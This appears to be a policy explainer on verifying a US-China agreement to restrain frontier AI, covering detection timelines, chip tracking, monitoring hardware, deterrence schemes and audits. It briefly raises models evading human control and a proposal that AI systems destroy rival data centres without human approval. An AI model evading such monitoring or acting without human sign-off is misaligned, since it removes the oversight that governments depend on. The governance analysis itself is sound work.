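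*AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral verification body. A country with frontier laboratories might inspect them leniently, or use inspections to spy on their rivals. Australia has no frontier models, so it has less reason to do either. It also hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests, the third most of any country.

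The Lowy Institute acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States. Beijing might therefore accept Australian technicians more readily than an Australian judge. Australia's AI Safety Institute also has no mandate for verification and only A$29.9 million in funding over four years. The Lowy Institute proposes starting with a research programme, with trials in working data centres.

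One way to reduce the problem of bias might be to copy the nuclear test network, whose staff collect and analyse signals but leave governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. An AI inspectorate could likewise publish what it measured without ruling on guilt. Rivals would accept that more easily, but the governments with the most at stake would still have to make the hardest decision, which is whether a violation occurred.

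### What could the other side do?

Cutting off chip supplies would hurt a country that imports chips. It would hurt the United States much less, since American companies design most AI chips. China, meanwhile, makes more of its own chips each year. Chips already installed would also keep working. Supporters of a supply ban can reply that it would still limit how far most violators could expand, with little risk of war.

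Sanctions suit smaller breaches. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo mentions tariffs, export controls and even exclusion from the Olympics. These would probably not stop an attempt to build superintelligence, but when a breach is worrying but not catastrophic, the threat of a modest penalty is more believable than the threat of a devastating one.

The injured country could also leave the agreement and restart its own programme. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes that withdrawal take effect after six months, while Scher and colleagues' treaty would require a year's notice. Notice periods discourage a country from leaving on impulse, but they would also hold back the victim of a breach while the violator gained a lead. Negotiators could solve this by allowing immediate suspension after a serious breach, but suspension would end the restraint that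 protected both countries.

Sabotage and force are the last resort. Scher and colleagues' treaty provides for "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, along with a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary ones. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, to which Scher and colleagues reply that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear exchange. A government might accept the risk of war if it shares their view of the danger, but almost certainly would not if it doubts it.

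### How fast must detection be?

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to act:

**time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time to break out**

Plan A would steadily shorten the time to break out, because countries would keep adding chips during the deal. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table assumes that an explosion would have taken a year in 2030. It applies Davidson's factor of five as well as 3.5 and 8, the two ends of the AI Futures Project's range.

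| Start of the explosion | 3.5 times faster per tenfold increase | 5 times faster | 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 2040 | 2.4 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |

In the middle column, an inspection in 2033 on the chemical weapons timetable would leave about six days to reach a finding and respond. In 2040, the explosion would end two hours after the notice period did. These figures are extrapolated a long way from a rough estimate, and something other than compute might slow the explosion. Even so, an agreement that allowed this much growth would need to replace most of the steps in the procedure with faster ones.

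Kokotajlo argues that Plan A's live, public research logs would allow faster detection than monthly audits, which would leave a cheat unchecked for a month at a time. But the logs would not make governments agree any faster about what they had seen.

### Letting a rival switch off the chips

For a quick response, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo described two versions to 80,000 Hours and would use both. In one, each country's chips would need regular codes from the other country to keep working. In the other, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites without attacking its homeland, and staff would probably destroy the chips before the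 other side could capture them.

Davidson's main worry is that neither country would punish a violation by destroying its rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, the country that punished a violation would expect to lose its own data centres, so fear of retaliation would protect the violator. The punishment would also do more damage as the economy came to depend on AI. To stop the violator from rebuilding quickly, the other country would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well.

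China might have a further reason to hesitate. According to Forethought, in the scenario's 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps a protected reserve in proportion to the computing power it had before the deal. The United States holds 80% of these reserves and China holds 8%. If only the reserves survived, the United States would have ten times as much computing power as China, up from less than twice as much.

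Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres is meant to involve a heavy loss, large enough that nobody would do it over a tariff but small enough that a country would do it to avoid losing everything. He concedes that some cases fall between these extremes. If an American company had a plausible argument that its superintelligence was safe, other governments might not be frightened enough to act. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to work on safety.

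Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable. It would also remove the people who might notice a false alarm, and in the earlier example 500 out of 501 alarms were false.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres invite a first strike. Nuclear missiles on submarines would survive a surprise attack, so their owner can wait, but a country that feared losing its data centres might act before it was sure. Building the sites abroad would reduce deaths, but not the temptation to strike first.

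### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They think the leading powers are already in this position because such projects are easy to sabotage.

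This has the advantage that nobody has to consent to inspections or win a vote. However, *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls it unrealistic and warns that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. It recommends making systems harder to disable. That could reduce the temptation to attack, but a state with well-protected data centres would also have less to fear if it decided to race.

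Another problem is knowing when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point about Plan A, but it also applies to MAIM. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, but the evidence of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and a government would find it hard to base a credible threat on that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose distinguishing dangerous projects from acceptable ones, building data centres away from cities and using AI to help inspect them. These measures are sensible, but they would require much of the verification that deterrence seemed to avoid.

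### Would governments act on the evidence?

Friedman argued more broadly in July 2026 that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule but cannot give either country a reason to keep the bargain as leaders, technology and relative power change. The terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would most dislike. The parties would also still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settled disputes. Friedman cites the scenario's own estimate of about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

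Another critic argued that month that officials can explain evidence away. Someone has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a secret project, and that person may be tired, ambitious or too close to the company involved. In several of the failures that the AI Futures Project itself imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or leaders approve a dangerous system because they want it to succeed.

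The best answer to both criticisms is that verification can change a government's best choice, whether or not it comes to trust its rival. Astral Codex Ten calls the proposed deal "trustless", meaning that each side would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could. In the trust dilemma described at the start, restraint becomes a country's best choice once it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back. If inspections raise its confidence from 50% to 80%, its best choice changes from racing to restraint, even if its opinion of the rival's character stays the same. When a country would otherwise gain by cheating, the risk of being caught can deter it.

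The countries' opposing incentives also help counter bias among officials. An American regulator might be tempted to excuse an American company, but Chinese officials reading the same logs would want to find any fault. Kokotajlo compares this to a court in which each side has a lawyer.

This answer does not help if one side thinks the agreement is worse than racing, so Friedman's objection about the terms still stands. The incentives are also weak when neither government wants to find a breach. If punishing one would severely damage both economies, Washington and Beijing might each find it convenient to accept the other's explanation.

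## How soon could the tools be used, and for how long would they work?

If governments signed an agreement tomorrow, inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and question the staff. They could not yet tell what those chips were computing if the operator was determined to hide it. Engineers are working on that problem, but better algorithms and the spread of chips are making it harder.

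### What works today

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include counters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits by itself.

The table sorts the main methods more simply. It combines some of those ratings with the results of experiments such as Kimpson's and Anthropic's.

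| Readiness | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Chip counts, seals and cameras | Cover only the sites inspectors can enter |
| Usable now | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Depend on what people know and will say |
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records | Leave out chips that owners run for themselves |
| Usable now | Electricity meters for whole sites | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
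| Shown on a small scale | Recognising training from power or network use | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
| Shown on a small scale | Replaying a sample of answers | No full-scale system yet |
| Shown on a small scale | Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | Dozens of times the original computation in the newest prototypes, and over a million times in one earlier test |
| Shown on a small scale | Memory wipes | Slow, and leave some memory unwiped |
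| Only designed | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | No working prototype |
| Only designed | Sealed evaluation room | Needs equipment and a third party that both sides accept |

A method's readiness also depends on whether the operator under inspection cooperates. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power and network use. The April study calls this deployable when the operator cooperates. A treaty verifier has to expect some operators to disguise the work, however, and the study says that nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who does.

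NVIDIA's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but its owner can reach the counters through the chip's firmware. A more secure design would put 10,000 small security blocks in each chip. Each block would have up to 40,000 transistors, and together they would use at most about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The study cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in April 2026, it would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034.

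Taps and replay could arrive sooner because they fit around existing chips. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Amodo has also graded the 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's version of this system requires. *Fides*, an open-source test program that tackles some of the tasks, lists nine of the grades:

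- **Active:** methods for replaying answers, and ways to cope with answers that vary.
- **Not started:** new types of tap, a fully repeatable inference system, and repeatable network traffic.
- **Not on track:** security for the replay computers, reporting of results, and devices that look for hidden signals.
- **Uncertain:** memory wipes.

In a simulation, *Fides* had about a 46% chance of catching a small amount of hidden training in each round of checks, which works out to more than 99.7% over ten rounds. But software cannot do six of the 17 tasks because they are physical, such as installing the taps and shielding the equipment.

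### Cost and time

The AI Futures Project estimates that developing the tools for Plan A would take one to two years and cost single-digit billions of dollars. The equipment would then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for one that costs $10 billion.

These are planning estimates, because nobody has run such a system at full scale. Costs this low are plausible only if simple devices can work with ordinary chips and inspectors need to replay only a small sample. Cankaya's similar target is only a design goal.

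The April study's timetable is much longer, at five and a half to eight years, mainly because on-chip metering has to wait for new chips to replace old ones. Plan A's estimate relies on external devices instead, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Harack and colleagues, who deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, also thought that governments could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Amodo's grades are a stronger reason to doubt the one-to-two-year estimate, since some necessary tasks have not begun and others are not on track.

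Cruder measures might give governments more time to develop verification. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses several that might take about a year to put in place, and argues that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its rough guess is that a cheat would then need at least another year to develop algorithms that get around the measure. That would give governments two years in total to work on verification, which might be enough to add sturdier security features to chips. The estimate assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up research. In an intelligence explosion, the cheat might get around the measures much sooner.

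### Signing before the tools exist

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a last resort for governments that do not trust the available monitoring. They could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This needs no new technology and exposes no model or customer data, but people would lose the services the chips provide.

At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, idling 20 million chips would waste about $960 million worth of computing a day. A week would cost $6.7 billion, which is within the AI Futures Project's range for the cost of developing the tools. Governments that might need a pause therefore have a strong financial reason to pay for the tools beforehand, even if the chance is small.

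Governments could shut down only some data centres and keep others running under much more intrusive inspection, with foreign officials reading code and work logs. Each data centre left running would preserve useful services but be harder to check than one with its power cut off. Shutting down declared chips would also not show whether a country had hidden others.

### Could governments wait?

A government that sees no need for restraint today might want it in five years. In a paper on whether restraint would still be possible by then, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

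| Type of problem | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips; chip factories in more countries | Difficult |
| Hardware | Ways to fool the monitoring | Reversible |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; entirely new methods | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | Training spread across small sites | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A company trains or releases one | Almost impossible |
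| Politics | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Difficult |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Reversible |

According to this argument, verification becomes harder once a dangerous model has been trained, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A company might need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a model but only a few to run it. Inspectors would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove that no copies remained.

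Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one, or if someone could modify it to do so. Under this broad definition, governments could lose much of their control before any model could directly cause a disaster.

Better algorithms would also shorten the useful life of the monitoring tools. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. One H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so it could train an equivalent model within a year once the compute requirement had fallen about 8,000-fold. That would take about eight years if the requirement fell threefold each year, about four at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, and a little over two at sixtyfold, the top of the range that Barnett cites. At Epoch AI's rate, counting chips would stop being useful for monitoring such training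 before on-chip metering could be widespread.

The calculation assumes that algorithms improve as much for tiny projects as for large ones, which some evidence contradicts. A ban on relevant research would also slow the decline. But hidden sites with hundreds or thousands of chips would become dangerous well before a single chip did, so planning on the full eight years would be unwise.

The wider argument is uncertain because the reversibility ratings are expert judgements and some of the 15 problems, such as a radically simpler way to make chips, are speculative. Barnett does not claim to know when the window will close, but says a "point of no return" may be difficult or impossible to recognise and recommends acting early for that reason.

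A government could start tracking every new chip now without slowing AI down, and decide later whether to restrict the chips' use. IFP favours an approach in which governments set risk thresholds for automated AI research and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only if the research crosses one. Waiting until then would postpone the loss of benefits such as new medicines, but it would work only if monitoring was already in place when research crossed the threshold.

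### A first step at home: showing how companies use compute

Companies could start by revealing how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule short of a shutdown needs this information. If a company agreed to wait three months before using a new model internally, for example, an auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's own chips were running the model and that nobody was using the customer version to do the company's research.

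Lifland also wants to slow research, not only delay training runs. Otherwise, better algorithms would accumulate during the delay and cause a burst of progress when training resumed. Davidson's proposal to cap hardware and let algorithms improve carries this risk. Lifland has "medium" confidence in the argument for disclosures.

In the most detailed plan, by Dean and Larsen, companies would log and classify their computing work, publish each category's share and have an outsider audit the result. Log entries for research would include code and datasets, while those for inference would usually include the conversation. If an AI agent started a research job, the log would connect the two. Work that made AI more capable would count as capabilities research even if it also improved safety. The public would not see the code or conversations, but would learn how much customer work fed back into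 training and which discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat, but this estimate comes from their own analysis rather than a trial. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported spending 20% of its compute on capabilities research might really be spending 26%. That is almost a third more than it reported, but still far below the 66% in their example of a company that has not slowed down.

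They worry especially that a company could use outside computing power or mislabel capabilities research as something else. They also want companies to publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. Companies would start with the safety framework that California requires, and later use financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Executives who faced real penalties would have a reason to check the figures themselves.

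### What if the auditor were foreign?

Much of this plan depends on the auditor and the company being subject to the same laws. An American auditor who stole a company's code could face an American court, but a Chinese auditor might take it back to China. The log would contain the code, datasets and customers' conversations that a rival most wants. A foreign auditor would probably have to work with cryptographic commitments and replay samples in a sealed room, and the tools for that are not ready.

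The penalties would also lose much of their force, because either government might protect a company that had misled the other on its behalf.

A foreign government would also care about chips that no company reports. Lifland says auditors need to verify a company's inventory as well as how it uses the chips. A treaty would have to extend those checks to the whole country, including military and intelligence agencies. If a company moved its secret research to a government data centre, a rival government could learn almost nothing about the national effort from the company's disclosure, even if it was accurate to within 6%.

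Domestic disclosures would still help prepare for a treaty, because companies would already have the logs and a common way to classify their work when talks began. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic to international limits as early as feasible.

### A Chinese and Western research agenda

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on international verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and 10 colleagues (2026), examines the possibilities and limits of such cooperation between the two countries. The paper, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, draws on past cooperation and presents this work as a way to expand cooperation on risks that cross borders. It is also meant to prepare for more capable AI, which may need more ambitious measures.

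Their starting point is that governments have to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "AI must stay under human control" is a goal, and no inspector could test it as written. Amodo Design gives three examples of narrower claims:

- A set of chips performs only inference.
- The model running on them is a particular one that has passed certain tests.
- A training run uses only the agreed code and data.

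None of these guarantees human control, so the negotiators would still have to decide which claims were worth checking.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking a claim, which they describe as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Interviews and audits would fit the first, zero-knowledge proofs the second, and network taps or power meters the third. For the claim about a tested model, a proof could establish that one answer came from that model, meters could show whether the chips did more work than the operator declared, and an auditor could ask the operator to explain any extra work.

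The paper also considers how the two countries could do research and development that both trust. It cautions that the methods "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. It offers an agenda for building a system but leaves some of the hardest choices open.

A joint test could follow the example of Lucid Computing, a startup whose work Amodo Design describes. Lucid has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to attack it. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. American and Chinese teams could attack the same tap in this way, much as American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments together in 1988. But each team would learn the other's methods of attack, so both might keep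 their best ones secret for later use.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two governments share information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Officials would handle the more sensitive exchanges, and experts outside government could discuss the rest. This would require much less access than an inspection, so the governments could begin with it. But even talks can stall. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition between the two countries makes any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to worries about intent, access and verification.

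### Would small steps come too late?

Whether there is time for this gradual path depends largely on how fast AI improves. In the podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

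A two-year programme that started in December 2026 would finish just before 2029, and governments would then have to install the equipment. Even on Erdil's more relaxed forecast, there is about a one-in-five chance that the tools would arrive too late to prevent such an explosion. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If he is right, governments would have little besides inspectors, intelligence-gathering and switched-off chips to verify an agreement.

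Supporters of small steps can reply that neither government currently accepts anything larger. A demand for immediate inspections might end the talks, while a successful joint test could make inspections easier to accept. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave enough time for on-chip metering even on the slowest estimate. Both men agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

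The gradual path is much riskier if each step has to wait for the one before. Governments could track chips, pay for prototypes and run joint tests at the same time, without first agreeing on what to limit. Tracking is especially urgent because chips that disappear now may be hard to find later, and almost every other tool depends on knowing where the chips are. Talks about sharing test methods can continue meanwhile, but they would not shorten the years it takes to build and install the equipment.
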